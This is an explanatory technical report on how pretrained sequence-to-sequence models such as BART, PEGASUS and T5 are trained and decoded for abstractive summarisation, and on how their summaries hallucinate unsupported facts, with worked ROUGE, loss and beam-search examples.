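# BART and other pretrained sequence-to-sequence models for abstractive summarisation, and their hallucination of facts

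## What is an abstractive summary, and what counts as a hallucination in it?

BART, PEGASUS and T5 are neural networks that can summarise a document in new words. Researchers at Facebook (BART) and Google (PEGASUS and T5) released them in late 2019. Each network first trains on large amounts of ordinary text, learning to restore passages that the developers have damaged or removed, and then trains on pairs of documents and human-written summaries. The resulting summaries are fluent, but they often contain hallucinations, which are statements that the document does not support.

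BART's developers, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), gave an example in *BART*. They ran the model on Wikinews articles about events too recent to be in its training text. They removed each article's first sentence, because the first sentence of a news story often serves as a summary. One article described research on coral reefs off Fiji. Where fish were plentiful, they ate algae and seaweed off the corals, which appeared to make the corals more resistant to a bacterium associated with bleaching. BART's one-sentence summary was that fisheries off Fiji are protecting the reefs from the harm done by a warming climate, "according to a study in the journal Science". Lewis and colleagues noted that the article does not support the claim about the journal.

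The claim is also slightly wrong. The details in the article (three corals, Fiji, the bacterium *Vibrio coralliilyticus*) match a study by Beatty, Valayil and colleagues, *Variable effects of local management on coral defenses*, published on 2 October 2019 in *Science Advances*, a separate journal from the same publisher as *Science*.

The word "fisheries" is arguably the worse error. Lewis and colleagues praised this part of the summary because it takes some inference to conclude from the article that fish protect reefs from warming, but fisheries are not fish. Beatty and colleagues compared reefs where Fijian villagers had banned fishing for 10 to 12 years with neighbouring reefs where fishing continued. One of the three corals had a stronger defence against the bacterium on the reefs without fishing, and the other two showed no difference. Georgia Tech's press release on the study, *Warming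 Impedes a Coral Defense, but Hungry Fish Enhance It* (2019), uses the phrase "fisheries regulations", which is close to the opposite of what BART wrote. A reader with only the summary could not notice either mistake.

### How the models write

BART, PEGASUS and T5 process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one such as *coralliilyticus* is split into several. All three are encoder-decoder models, also called sequence-to-sequence models because they turn one sequence of tokens into another. The encoder reads the whole document and converts each token into a list of numbers that reflects both the token and its surroundings. The decoder then writes the summary one token at a time.

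See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, set out the decoder's work for an older network of this design, and the outline holds for BART too. At each step the decoder computes a weight for every token in the source. These weights add up to one, and engineers call them attention. The decoder uses them to form a weighted average of the encoder's numbers, combines that average with its record of the summary so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. One token joins the summary, and the process repeats until the decoder produces an end marker. For a document x and a summary with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole summary is the product of the steps:

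P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

Every factor depends on the document and also on the words already written. No step compares the finished sentence with the document.

An extractive summary consists of passages, usually whole sentences, that a program copies from the source. An abstractive summary may contain words and phrases that the source lacks. *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond* (Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a compressed paraphrase of the main contents. In an example from See and colleagues, the summary of a football report reads "Germany beat Argentina 2-0", although the report uses "victorious" and "win" but never "beat". See and colleagues point out that copying large chunks of text guarantees a basic level of grammar and accuracy. Only an abstractive system can paraphrase and generalise,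 but the new words it produces may be wrong.

Some systems mix the two approaches. See and colleagues built a pointer-generator network, which can generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. At each step it computes a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two. They designed it partly to reproduce details more accurately, which makes its performance on the London article below more striking.

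### Two news datasets

To learn summarisation, a model needs many documents that already have summaries. The human-written summary paired with each document in a dataset is called the reference summary. The model is trained to produce this summary, and in testing its output is compared with it. Commissioning hundreds of thousands of summaries would be expensive, so researchers looked for text on news websites to use instead.

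Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built the dataset XSum, short for "extreme summarization", from 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each article opens with an introductory sentence, which is labelled in the page's code and typically written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues used this sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the document. They assigned 204,045 pairs to training, 11,332 to validation (for adjusting the model) and 11,334 to testing. In one pair, the document reports that a middle-aged man and a young girl died on a Portuguese beach, and the reference summary describes them as "a man and a child".

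This method yields professional prose at almost no cost, but its weakness is that the journalists wrote these sentences as introductions. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, observe that such sentences often contain true information missing from the rest of the article. A writer who gives a full name or a date in the first line has little reason to repeat it later.

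CNN/DailyMail was first collected for question answering. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, gathered about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both sites add bullet points to their articles summarising parts of the story. Hermann and colleagues turned each bullet point into questions by blanking out one name at a time, as in "Producer X will not press charges against Jeremy Clarkson, his lawyer says". Nallapati and colleagues then adapted the collection for summarisation by joining each article's bullet points into a reference summary. The version that See and colleagues used has 287,226 training pairs, 13,368 validation pairs and 11,490 test pairs. Its articles average 781 tokens and its reference summaries 56 tokens, or nearly four sentences.

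Hermann and colleagues stressed that the bullet points do not simply copy sentences from the articles. The analysis in *Newsroom* (2018), a paper that introduced another news dataset, nevertheless found a strong bias towards extraction in CNN/DailyMail. Both observations can be right, because a bullet point can reuse most of an article's wording without repeating any sentence whole. Narayan and colleagues measured how much of the wording in each set of references is new:

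| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average article length, in words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average reference length, in words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Single words in the reference that are absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Two-word sequences absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |
| Four-word sequences absent from the article | 80% | 80% | 98% |

A paraphrase of a fully supported fact also produces new four-word sequences, so new wording does not always mean new content. Still, a model trained on XSum learns to depart much further from its source than one trained on CNN/DailyMail. The BART model that wrote about the coral reefs was trained on XSum.

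### ROUGE, and a false summary that scores well

The usual score for a generated summary is ROUGE, which measures its overlap with the reference summary. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Let c be the number of words in the generated summary, r the number in the reference, and m the number that they share, where a repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in both. Then:

precision P = m / c

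recall R = m / r

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2m / (c + r)

Papers usually multiply the result by 100. ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L applies it to the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Earlier work often reported only recall, but Nallapati and colleagues preferred F1 because recall measured over a full summary unfairly favours long summaries.

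An XSum article illustrates the calculation. The BBC's *Zac Goldsmith chosen as Conservative London mayoral candidate*, which reports his nomination in 2015, opens with the 16-word sentence used as the reference summary: "Zac Goldsmith will contest the 2016 London mayoral election for the Conservatives ...". Maynez and colleagues printed five systems' summaries of this article. A model that starts from BERT, an earlier pretrained network, produced "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election". That sentence has 11 words and shares nine with the reference (Zac, Goldsmith, has, been, contest, the, London, mayoral and election). Its ROUGE-1 F1 is therefore 2 × 9 / (11 + 16) = 0.667, or 66.7.

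Average scores over a whole test set are much lower. Lewis and colleagues reported a ROUGE-1 of 45.1 for BART on XSum and 44.2 on CNN/DailyMail. See and colleagues found that taking the first three sentences of each CNN/DailyMail article scored 40.3, slightly more than the 39.5 of their best abstractive network. Such copying does poorly on XSum, where the first sentence of the remaining article scores 16.3, and even the best single sentence, which Narayan and colleagues chose using the reference summary, averages only 29.8.

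The pointer-generator network's summary of the Goldsmith article begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London" and ends "to elect a new Conservative MP". Almost everything in it is wrong. Goldsmith's first name is Zac, and he was a Conservative who did not lead UKIP, the UK Independence Party. He had won a nomination, and the election was still months away. But the summary shares eight words with the reference. Five are identical (Goldsmith, has, been, the and London), and three match once the scoring program has stripped their endings (elected and election, mayor and mayoral, Conservative and Conservatives). The summary has 19 words and the reference has 16, so precision is 8/19, recall is 8/16, and F1 is 16/35, or 45.7%, slightly above BART's average on the whole dataset.

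A summary that the article supports can also score low. One made-up example is "The Richmond Park MP is the Tory candidate to succeed Boris Johnson." The article supports this sentence, but it shares only two occurrences of "the" with the reference, so it scores 2 × 2 / (12 + 16), or 14.3.

ROUGE still has some value, since it scored the accurate summary above the false one. The gap is wider on ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, where the BERT-based model scores 40.0 and the pointer-generator network 6.1. But neither calculation uses the source document. ROUGE measures how closely a summary resembles one sentence written by a journalist, so a summary can score well while getting the name and the event wrong.

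### Kinds of hallucination

Maynez and colleagues define a hallucination as a span of a summary that the input document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count. They also had trained annotators mark errors in the summaries of 500 XSum articles.

An intrinsic hallucination misstates or wrongly combines material that is in the source. Another model's summary of the Goldsmith article begins "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions Khan as the Labour candidate and also mentions the office of mayor, which Boris Johnson held at the time, but the model wrongly combined the two. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that a reader cannot infer from the source. "Nigel" is an example because nobody of that name appears in the article, although UKIP's actual leader was Nigel Farage. In the coral summary, the journal *Science* is an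 extrinsic hallucination, and "fisheries" for "fish" is best seen as an intrinsic one.

Definitions of the two categories differ. Later surveys often reserve "intrinsic" for statements that contradict the source. Maynez and colleagues define it more broadly, classing "former London mayor" as intrinsic because the article does not confirm it. This report uses the broader definition.

One of the five systems, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT model, produced a summary of the Goldsmith article that mentions "the 2016 London mayoral election". The summary also calls the candidate "Zac Goldwin" and has him bidding to represent Labour, but the year is correct. The year is still an extrinsic hallucination, because it is not in the document the model received, where the nearest thing is a remark that Johnson would step down "next year". On the BBC's page, the year appears in the opening sentence,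 which Narayan and colleagues removed to serve as the reference summary. By the same definition, the reference summary, against which ROUGE scores every system, also contains a hallucination. Whether a span is a hallucination therefore depends on which text counts as the source, since a person reading the full page would find the year supported.

### Faithful and factual

The year shows why two questions need separate words. A summary is faithful if the source document supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. The two can come apart in both directions:

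| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The source supports it | Goldsmith "has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election" | An error in the source that the summary repeats |
| The source does not support it | "2016" | "Nigel"; "the journal Science" |

Researchers have used "factual" in two senses. See and colleagues tested an early sequence-to-sequence model on a report about Nigeria's president-elect, who was confident that his administration could thwart criminals and others contributing to the country's instability. In the model's summary, he was confident that he could "destabilize nigeria's economy". See and colleagues called this a factual error, meaning that the summary disagreed with the article. Maynez and colleagues use "factual" to mean true in the world, so in their terms a hallucination can be factual. From here on, "factual" means true in the world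 and "faithful" means in agreement with the source, even where the paper under discussion uses "factual" for both.

The meaning of "hallucination" has also shifted. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, through summarisation to its common meaning today, a fluent but false statement about the world. In their hypothetical example, a model is given a passage in which Sherlock Holmes's address is 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

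Liu and colleagues sensibly propose that every evaluation should state what it takes as the truth, what information the model has, and which source prevails in a conflict. For summarisation, the document prevails. However, their formal definition fits summaries imperfectly because it sorts claims into true, false and unknown, and counts only the false ones as hallucinations. If a document names no journal, the claim about *Science* is unknown, so the best-known error in the BART paper would not seem to count as a hallucination unless one treats unmentioned claims as false. This report uses the older definition from summarisation research, which does cover this error. It defines a hallucination as a span that the source does not support, whether or not the span is true. Researchers disagree about whether a true addition such as "2016" is a fault.

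## How are BART and its relatives pretrained?

The article on coral reefs did not mention *Science*, so the journal's name in BART's summary must have come from the model's training. Most of that training was pretraining, in which BART restored damaged passages from books, news and web pages. A much smaller stage, fine-tuning, followed on articles paired with summaries. BART, PEGASUS, T5 and MASS, a slightly earlier model from Microsoft, differ mainly in the design of their pretraining.

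### The network

BART is a Transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 for translation. Its basic operation is self-attention, which replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of the sequence's items. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5, write this as

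yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the list of numbers that represents token j, and wᵢⱼ is a weight that the network computes from the sequence itself. Each layer of a Transformer computes several such averages in parallel and then passes every position through a small additional network.

The large version of BART, which is the one that wrote the coral summary, works as follows:

1. The encoder turns each input token into a list of 1,024 numbers (the "hidden size") and revises these lists in 12 successive layers. Every token can draw on tokens both before and after it, so the encoder is bidirectional.
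2. The decoder also has 12 layers. Each begins with self-attention over the output so far, with wᵢⱼ set to zero whenever j is greater than i. No position can draw on later ones, which is why the decoder works from left to right.
3. Each decoder layer then applies attention to the encoder's final lists of numbers. This step, called cross-attention, is the only route by which the input can influence the output.
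4. The decoder's final numbers determine the probabilities for the next token.

Lewis and colleagues describe BART as a combination of two earlier designs, BERT and GPT. BERT has a bidirectional encoder, but it predicts missing tokens independently of one another, so it is hard to use for generating text. GPT generates fluent text from left to right, but its representation of each word can't draw on the words after it. BART's cross-attention gives it about 10% more parameters than the equivalent BERT model.

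Raffel and colleagues tested whether the encoder-decoder design helps. They pretrained several networks to restore missing text, fine-tuned them on CNN/DailyMail and compared their ROUGE-2 scores. The pretrained encoder-decoder scored 19.24, a single left-to-right stack 17.93, and an encoder-decoder with no pretraining 17.60. The encoder-decoder needed about the same computation as the single stack but had twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It scored 18.78 when its two halves shared one set of parameters, so extra size explains only part of the gap.

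### Damage and repair

In pretraining, a program damages a document and BART learns to reproduce the original. Let x₁ to xₙ be the original tokens, x̃ the damaged copy and θ the network's parameters. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, x̃; θ)

The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole original text given the damaged copy, which takes the place of the article in summarisation. A correct token adds 0.1 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. At each step the decoder receives the true preceding tokens, even where its own predictions would have been wrong.

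The loss works with any kind of damage, including kinds that change the document's length. Lewis and colleagues tried five. The table applies them to a made-up document of two sentences, where ■ stands for the mask token:

| Damage | What the encoder receives |
|---|---|
| None | Fish eat the algae. The corals recover. |
| Token masking | Fish ■ the algae. The ■ recover. |
| Token deletion | Fish the algae. The recover. |
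| Text infilling | Fish ■. The corals recover. |
| Sentence permutation | The corals recover. Fish eat the algae. |
| Document rotation | algae. The corals recover. Fish eat the |

Token masking, which comes from BERT, leaves a mask where each missing token was. Deletion leaves no mask, so the model also has to determine where tokens are missing. In text infilling, a single mask replaces a whole span, here "eat the algae", and the model has to predict how many tokens are missing. Permutation shuffles the sentences. Rotation starts the document at a random token and moves everything before that point to the end, so the model has to identify the original beginning.

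Infilling became BART's main form of damage. One of the Wikinews articles on which Lewis and colleagues tried the finished model describes Eliud Kipchoge's marathon in under two hours, and includes the sentence "It was an event specifically designed to help Kipchoge break the two hour barrier." If each of its 14 words counts as one token, infilling could run like this:

1. Set the number of tokens to hide. BART's final training used 30%, which is 4.2 tokens here. A reimplementation of the procedure hosted on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, rounds such numbers up, giving 5.
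2. Draw span lengths until they add up to at least 5. The lengths follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 3, in which the probability of length k is 3ᵏe⁻³/k!. A length of 0 comes up 5% of the time, 1 comes up 15%, 2 and 3 come up 22% each, 4 comes up 17%, and anything longer 18%. Suppose the draws are 3, 0 and 2.
3. Pick places at random and put one mask in each. The span of three might be "specifically designed to" and the span of two "two hour". The span of zero hides nothing and simply inserts a mask between two neighbouring words. (The reimplementation leaves out this last case.)

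The encoder then receives:

It was an event ■ help ■ Kipchoge break the ■ barrier.

The decoder has to write out all 14 words, so it must infer that the middle mask hides nothing. The words "two hour" are recoverable because the article gives Kipchoge's time as 1 hour 59 minutes 40.2 seconds. "Specifically designed to" is harder to recover, because "set up to" would fit just as well but the loss counts only the original wording as correct. This example doesn't show whether such guesswork carries over into summaries.

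### Which damage works best?

To compare the options, Lewis and colleagues trained a series of smaller models, most with 6 layers on each side and a hidden size of 768, for a million steps on books and Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned each on several tasks and measured its perplexity on the human-written text. For a reference summary y with n tokens and an article x,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) )

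Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the correct next tokens, so lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

| Pretraining | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 7.00 | 6.56 | 21.40 |
| Predicting one masked half of the text (based on MASS) | 6.80 | 6.19 | 23.40 |
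| BART, token masking | 7.08 | 6.10 | 25.05 |
| BART, token deletion | 6.90 | 5.87 | 24.61 |
| BART, text infilling | 6.61 | 5.83 | 24.26 |
| BART, sentence permutation | 10.93 | 7.89 | 41.87 |
| BART, document rotation | 17.14 | 10.59 | 53.69 |
| BART, infilling and permutation | 6.62 | 5.41 | 24.17 |

On XSum, a perplexity of 6.61 corresponds to a probability of about 15% for each correct token, and 17.14 to about 6%. Differences in per-token probability compound over a summary, so the infilling model typically assigns a 23-token reference summary about 100,000 times the probability that the model trained only on shuffled sentences does.

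Infilling was the best single form of damage on both summarisation datasets. Shuffling and rotation did badly alone, presumably because every word is still there to copy and the model gets little practice at predicting words from their context. Raffel and colleagues similarly found that restoring the order of shuffled tokens was the weakest of the three broad approaches they tested. Adding sentence shuffling to infilling lowered perplexity on CNN/DailyMail from 5.83 to 5.41 but made no difference on XSum. Lewis and colleagues kept the combination for the final model because they hypothesised that a larger network would learn more from shuffling, but they did not report a full-size run without shuffling.

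XSum's reference summaries include details that are not in the articles, and a model that guesses these details well gets a lower perplexity. The perplexity ranking in the table is therefore no evidence about which model is most faithful.

ELI5 is the exception to BART's good results. In this dataset, the model receives a question and some supporting documents and must write a long, explanatory answer. The plain language model, which is BART's decoder without the encoder or cross-attention, did best. Lewis and colleagues suggest that BART is less effective when the input only loosely constrains the output. The results on the two summarisation datasets are consistent with this. The plain language model's perplexity is 13% higher than the infilling model's on CNN/DailyMail, where summaries stay close to the article, but only 6% higher on XSum, where they do not. This evidence is suggestive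 at most, since it comes from two datasets with one reported figure for each model.

Lewis and colleagues trained the final model on 160 GB of news, books, stories and web text. They masked 30% of the tokens in each document, shuffled all the sentences, and trained for 500,000 steps of 8,000 sequences each. They took the text, batch size and number of steps from RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT. Raffel and colleagues estimate that RoBERTa trained on roughly 2.2 trillion tokens, about twice as many as T5, so BART, with the same settings, must have gone through its text many times.

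### MASS, T5 and PEGASUS

MASS came out a few months before BART. Song, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *MASS*, masked one continuous fragment of a sentence, about half its length, and trained the decoder to produce only that fragment. If the fragment runs from position u to position v, and x∖ᵤ:ᵥ is the sentence with those positions masked, the loss for one sentence is

L(θ) = − Σₜ₌ᵤ…ᵥ log P(xₜ | xᵤ, …, xₜ₋₁, x∖ᵤ:ᵥ; θ)

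The decoder does not receive the words outside the fragment, so it has to get them from the encoder through cross-attention. Song and colleagues varied the fragment's length. Masking a single token makes the task essentially the same as BERT's, and masking the whole sentence makes it the same as GPT's. Fragments of about half the sentence gave the best results on translation, headline writing and dialogue.

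T5 also leaves the intact text out of its target, but it removes several short spans. A numbered marker replaces each one. In an example from Raffel and colleagues, the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" becomes

Thank you ■₁ me to your party ■₂ week.

and the decoder has to write

■₁ for inviting ■₂ last ■₃

where the final marker signals the end. The finished T5 models trained with 15% of tokens removed, in spans averaging three tokens. In a passage of 500 tokens, that means 25 spans and 75 missing tokens. The training text was C4, about 750 GB of English web pages that Raffel and colleagues had filtered, and each model processed about a trillion tokens of it. The largest has 11 billion parameters. Raffel and colleagues also mixed examples of their test tasks, CNN/DailyMail among them, into pretraining, so the original T5 had practised on news summaries before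 fine-tuning began. T5.1.1, a later version, trained on span corruption alone. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that such a model has never received ordinary text without markers, or had to write any.

PEGASUS is the only one of the four whose developers designed the pretraining specifically for summarisation. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, removed whole sentences from a document and trained the model to write them, one after another, from what remained. They wanted the missing sentences to resemble a summary, so they chose the ones that overlapped most with the rest of the text. For a document D, each sentence xᵢ gets the score

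sᵢ = ROUGE-1 F1 (xᵢ, D without xᵢ)

and the program removes the sentences with the highest scores. This worked better than removing sentences at random or taking them from the start of the document. Removing 15% of sentences was best for CNN/DailyMail and 30% for XSum, and no dataset did best with half or more removed. In the final model, which has 16 layers on each side and 568 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues selected 45% of sentences but left a fifth of those in the input, so that the model would also learn to copy. They dropped BERT-style token masking after finding that it helped early in pretraining and held the model back later.

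One version of PEGASUS was pretrained on C4 and another on HugeNews, a collection of 1.5 billion news and news-like articles. HugeNews worked better for news summaries, and C4 for informal material such as Reddit posts. PEGASUS's pretraining is especially close to the XSum task, in which a model learns to write an article's missing first sentence from the rest. During pretraining, PEGASUS had already learned to generate missing sentences from a very large number of news stories, presumably including many in which the missing sentence held details found nowhere else in the story.

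Zhang and colleagues found that 15% to 20% of the XSum test set overlapped heavily with pages in C4, so the pretraining data contained some of the answers. Leaving those examples out changed the ROUGE scores by no more than 1%. Where the overlap was complete, the model's summaries were still very different from the human ones, so memorised answers do not explain its scores.

| | MASS | BART | T5 | PEGASUS |
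|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the input | One fragment, about half of a sentence | Spans averaging 3 tokens, 30% of the text, plus the sentence order | Spans averaging 3 tokens, 15% of the text | Whole sentences that overlap with the rest |
| Output | The fragment | The entire original document | The missing spans, with markers | The missing sentences |
| Similarity to summarising | Writes continuous text based on an input | Processes a whole document and writes complete sentences, many of them largely copied | Produces a short output from a long input | Produces a few central sentences from a long document |
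| Difference from summarising | Works on single sentences | The output is as long as the original | The output is a list of fragments | The missing sentences may contain facts that the input lacks |

### Does it matter how closely pretraining resembles summarising?

The pretraining objective matters a great deal before fine-tuning. *Generating Multiple-Length Summaries via Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization* (2022) reports that BART without fine-tuning returned 82% of input texts unchanged and shortened only 3%. Its training rewards this copying, because BART learns to restore corrupted text and an uncorrupted input needs no changes. PEGASUS without fine-tuning scored a ROUGE-2 of 13.28 on CNN/DailyMail, well above the 8.27 of GPT-2, a language model with about twice as many parameters.

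Results after fine-tuning are mixed on whether a model should restore the full text, as BART does. Song and colleagues had argued against it because the decoder can copy the intact words. Lewis and colleagues found that the task based on MASS beat BART with token masking on XSum (perplexity of 6.80 against 7.08), but infilling beat both. Raffel and colleagues found almost no difference on CNN/DailyMail between restoring the full text and writing only the missing spans, with ROUGE-2 scores of 19.16 and 19.24. They chose to write only the missing spans because shorter targets make training faster.

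The advantage of removing whole sentences, as PEGASUS does, is also uncertain. *LongT5* (2021), which adapts T5 to long documents, reports that PEGASUS's objective beat span corruption on two collections of scientific papers when both models had processed the same amount of text. But in *A Thorough Evaluation of Task-Specific Pretraining for Summarization*, Rothe, Maynez and Narayan (2021) ran a controlled comparison of span corruption with three objectives designed for summarisation, and concluded that general-purpose pretraining is enough in most cases. PEGASUS's objective is probably helpful for some kinds of document but not essential.

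A stranger experiment suggests that much of the benefit has little to do with language. Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021), in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, generated documents from 5,000 meaningless three-letter "words", chosen at random. They pretrained a small T5 network on these documents, using tasks such as restoring masked passages and reordering sentences, and then fine-tuned it on 10,000 real examples from each dataset. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

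| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| Pretraining on nonsense | 35.8 | 21.5 |
| The official T5 model | 39.4 | 29.2 |

Pretraining on nonsense text produced 88% of the official model's gain on CNN/DailyMail and 44% on XSum. Random words can't be predicted from their neighbours, so the network can have learned little except how to copy. Krishna and colleagues tested this by changing the masking task so that the model wrote only the missing words and copied nothing. Its score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 34.5 to 10.2, barely above the score of a network with no pretraining.

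The experiment used a small network and few fine-tuning examples, conditions where a model without pretraining does exceptionally badly, so the percentages may not hold for a full-size BART. The contrast between the datasets is still informative. For summaries that stay close to the article, most of the benefit of pretraining in this test was the ability to copy. On XSum, more than half of the gain depended on something else in the official model's training, most likely its exposure to real text, from which a model can learn how to paraphrase and which names and dates tend to go together.

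## How is a pretrained model turned into a summariser?

Before fine-tuning, BART usually returns an intact article unchanged. During fine-tuning, the encoder receives an intact article and the decoder learns to produce its reference summary. Training starts from the pretrained parameters and adjusts all of them.

### One training step

The loss is almost the same as in pretraining, with the reference summary in place of the original text. Lewis and colleagues also applied label smoothing, which discourages the model from becoming too certain. For an article x, a reference summary with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, and a vocabulary of V tokens (about 50,000 for BART), the loss is

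L = − Σₜ [ (1 − ε) log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + (ε/V) Σᵥ log P(v | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) ]

where v runs over the whole vocabulary and ε is 0.1. Without smoothing, the ideal prediction would give the reference token a probability of 1. With it, the ideal is about 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 is spread evenly over the vocabulary.

Take the made-up article "Fish eat the algae. The corals recover." and the reference summary "Fish help corals". The probabilities in this table are invented:

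| The decoder has received | Reference token | Probability | −log P |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Fish | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Fish | help | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Fish help | corals | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Fish help corals | (end) | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Before smoothing, the loss is 4.42, and most of it comes from "help". Suppose the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.70 at that point, because the article continues that way. The network produces a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of this loss with respect to each score is the predicted probability minus the ideal one, which is 0.05 − 0.9 = −0.85 for "help" and 0.70 − 0 = 0.70 for "eat". Training therefore changes the parameters slightly to raise the score of "help" and lower that of "eat".

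In the third row the decoder receives "Fish help", even though its own prediction would have given "Fish eat". This practice is called teacher forcing, and pretraining uses it too. It makes training fast because every input is available in advance, so the network can process all the rows at once. But the decoder is never trained to continue from its own mistakes, which it has to do when it writes a real summary.

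### How many examples does it take?

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned PEGASUS on XSum for 80,000 steps of 256 pairs, or about 100 passes through the training set. They also tried much smaller sets of examples. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

| Pairs used for fine-tuning | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.3 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 19.4 | 37.3 |
| 100 | 39.1 | 40.3 |
| 1,000 | 41.6 | 41.7 |
| 10,000 | 44.7 | 42.5 |
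| All | 47.2 | 44.2 |

Fine-tuned on 100 pairs, PEGASUS beat a smaller Transformer that was trained on all of XSum without pretraining and scored 30.8. PEGASUS probably learned little from those pairs beyond how to write one sentence of about 23 words in the style of a BBC introduction, since a hundred examples are too few for a network to learn much about English or the news. The table somewhat understates how much human-written material was used, because Zhang and colleagues also used validation examples to choose which version of each model to keep.

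Fine-tuning on a small dataset carries its own risks. In *Deep learning and abstractive summarisation for radiological reports*, Benzoni, Langhals and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PEGASUS on about 2,700 chest X-ray reports, most of which conclude that nothing is wrong. A version already fine-tuned on XSum reached a ROUGE-1 of 45.7 after six passes through the data. At that stage it wrote either "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality" or nothing, and it was no better at telling normal from abnormal reports than a program that labels every report normal. With more training, it produced strings such as "Nurse Nurse…" before it began to report actual findings. The large version of PEGASUS-X, a variant built for long documents, never mastered the task, and one of its summaries was "Everton defenders are grossly clear of left lung effusion."

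### How the finished model writes

A finished summariser has no reference summary to draw on, so the decoder continues from its own earlier tokens. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search instead keeps several partial summaries and extends them all. Lewis and colleagues kept five. The following example keeps two, for the same article about fish, and again the probabilities are invented:

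1. "Fish" has a probability of 0.5 and "Corals" 0.4. The search keeps both.
2. "Corals" continues with "recover" (0.9), which gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. "Fish" continues with "help" (0.4), which gives 0.20, or with "eat" (0.35), which gives 0.175. The search keeps "Corals recover" and "Fish help".
3. "Corals recover" can end there (0.5), which gives a finished summary with a probability of 0.18, or continue with "when" (0.45), which gives 0.162. "Fish help" continues with "corals" (0.7), which gives 0.14. The search stores the finished summary and carries on with the other two.
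4. "Corals recover when" continues with "fish" (0.9), which gives 0.146. "Fish help corals" continues with "recover" (0.9), which gives 0.126.
5. "Fish help corals recover" ends (0.9), with a final probability of 0.113. The search has two finished summaries and stops.

Greedy decoding would have started with "Fish" and arrived at "Fish help corals recover", missing the more probable "Corals recover".

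Multiplying probabilities favours short summaries, because every extra token lowers the product. Developers correct for this with a length penalty. In the usual version for BART, the program ranks finished summaries by

score(y) = log P(y | x) / nᵅ

where n is the number of tokens, here including the end marker, and the developers choose α. The summary with the score closest to zero wins:

| | Tokens | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
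|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corals recover | 3 | −1.71 | −0.57 | −0.19 |
| Fish help corals recover | 5 | −2.18 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

The shorter summary scores higher without the correction, but the longer one scores higher when α is 1 or 2. A larger length penalty favours longer summaries, despite its name. PEGASUS uses a similar formula with (5 + n)/6 in place of n.

Lewis and colleagues tuned α and the length limits on the validation data. The published CNN/DailyMail model on Hugging Face is set to use four beams, an α of 2, and a length of 56 to 142 tokens. For XSum, a configuration file on Hugging Face specifies six beams, an α of 1, and 11 to 62 tokens. The program enforces the minimum by setting the end marker's probability to zero until the summary reaches that length. The CNN/DailyMail model therefore has to write at least 56 tokens, even if the news in an article would fit in 20.

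BART's decoder also cannot repeat a trigram, a sequence of three tokens. If a summary already contains "Syrian Democratic Forces", and each word is one token, then "Forces" gets a probability of zero the next time "Syrian Democratic" appears. This prevents loops, but it can also block a correct name. The recipe in OpenNMT's *Summarization CNN/DM*, a guide for another software package, exempts trigrams that contain a full stop or a sentence marker. Zhang and colleagues found repetition rare in PEGASUS's summaries and did nothing to prevent it.

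Decoding takes longer with more beams. *Num_beams*, a post on Hugging Face's forum, reports that using fewer beams than the default made models 20% to 100% faster, and lists reduced settings for users who want speed. Researchers later designed decoding rules that also check the summary against the article.

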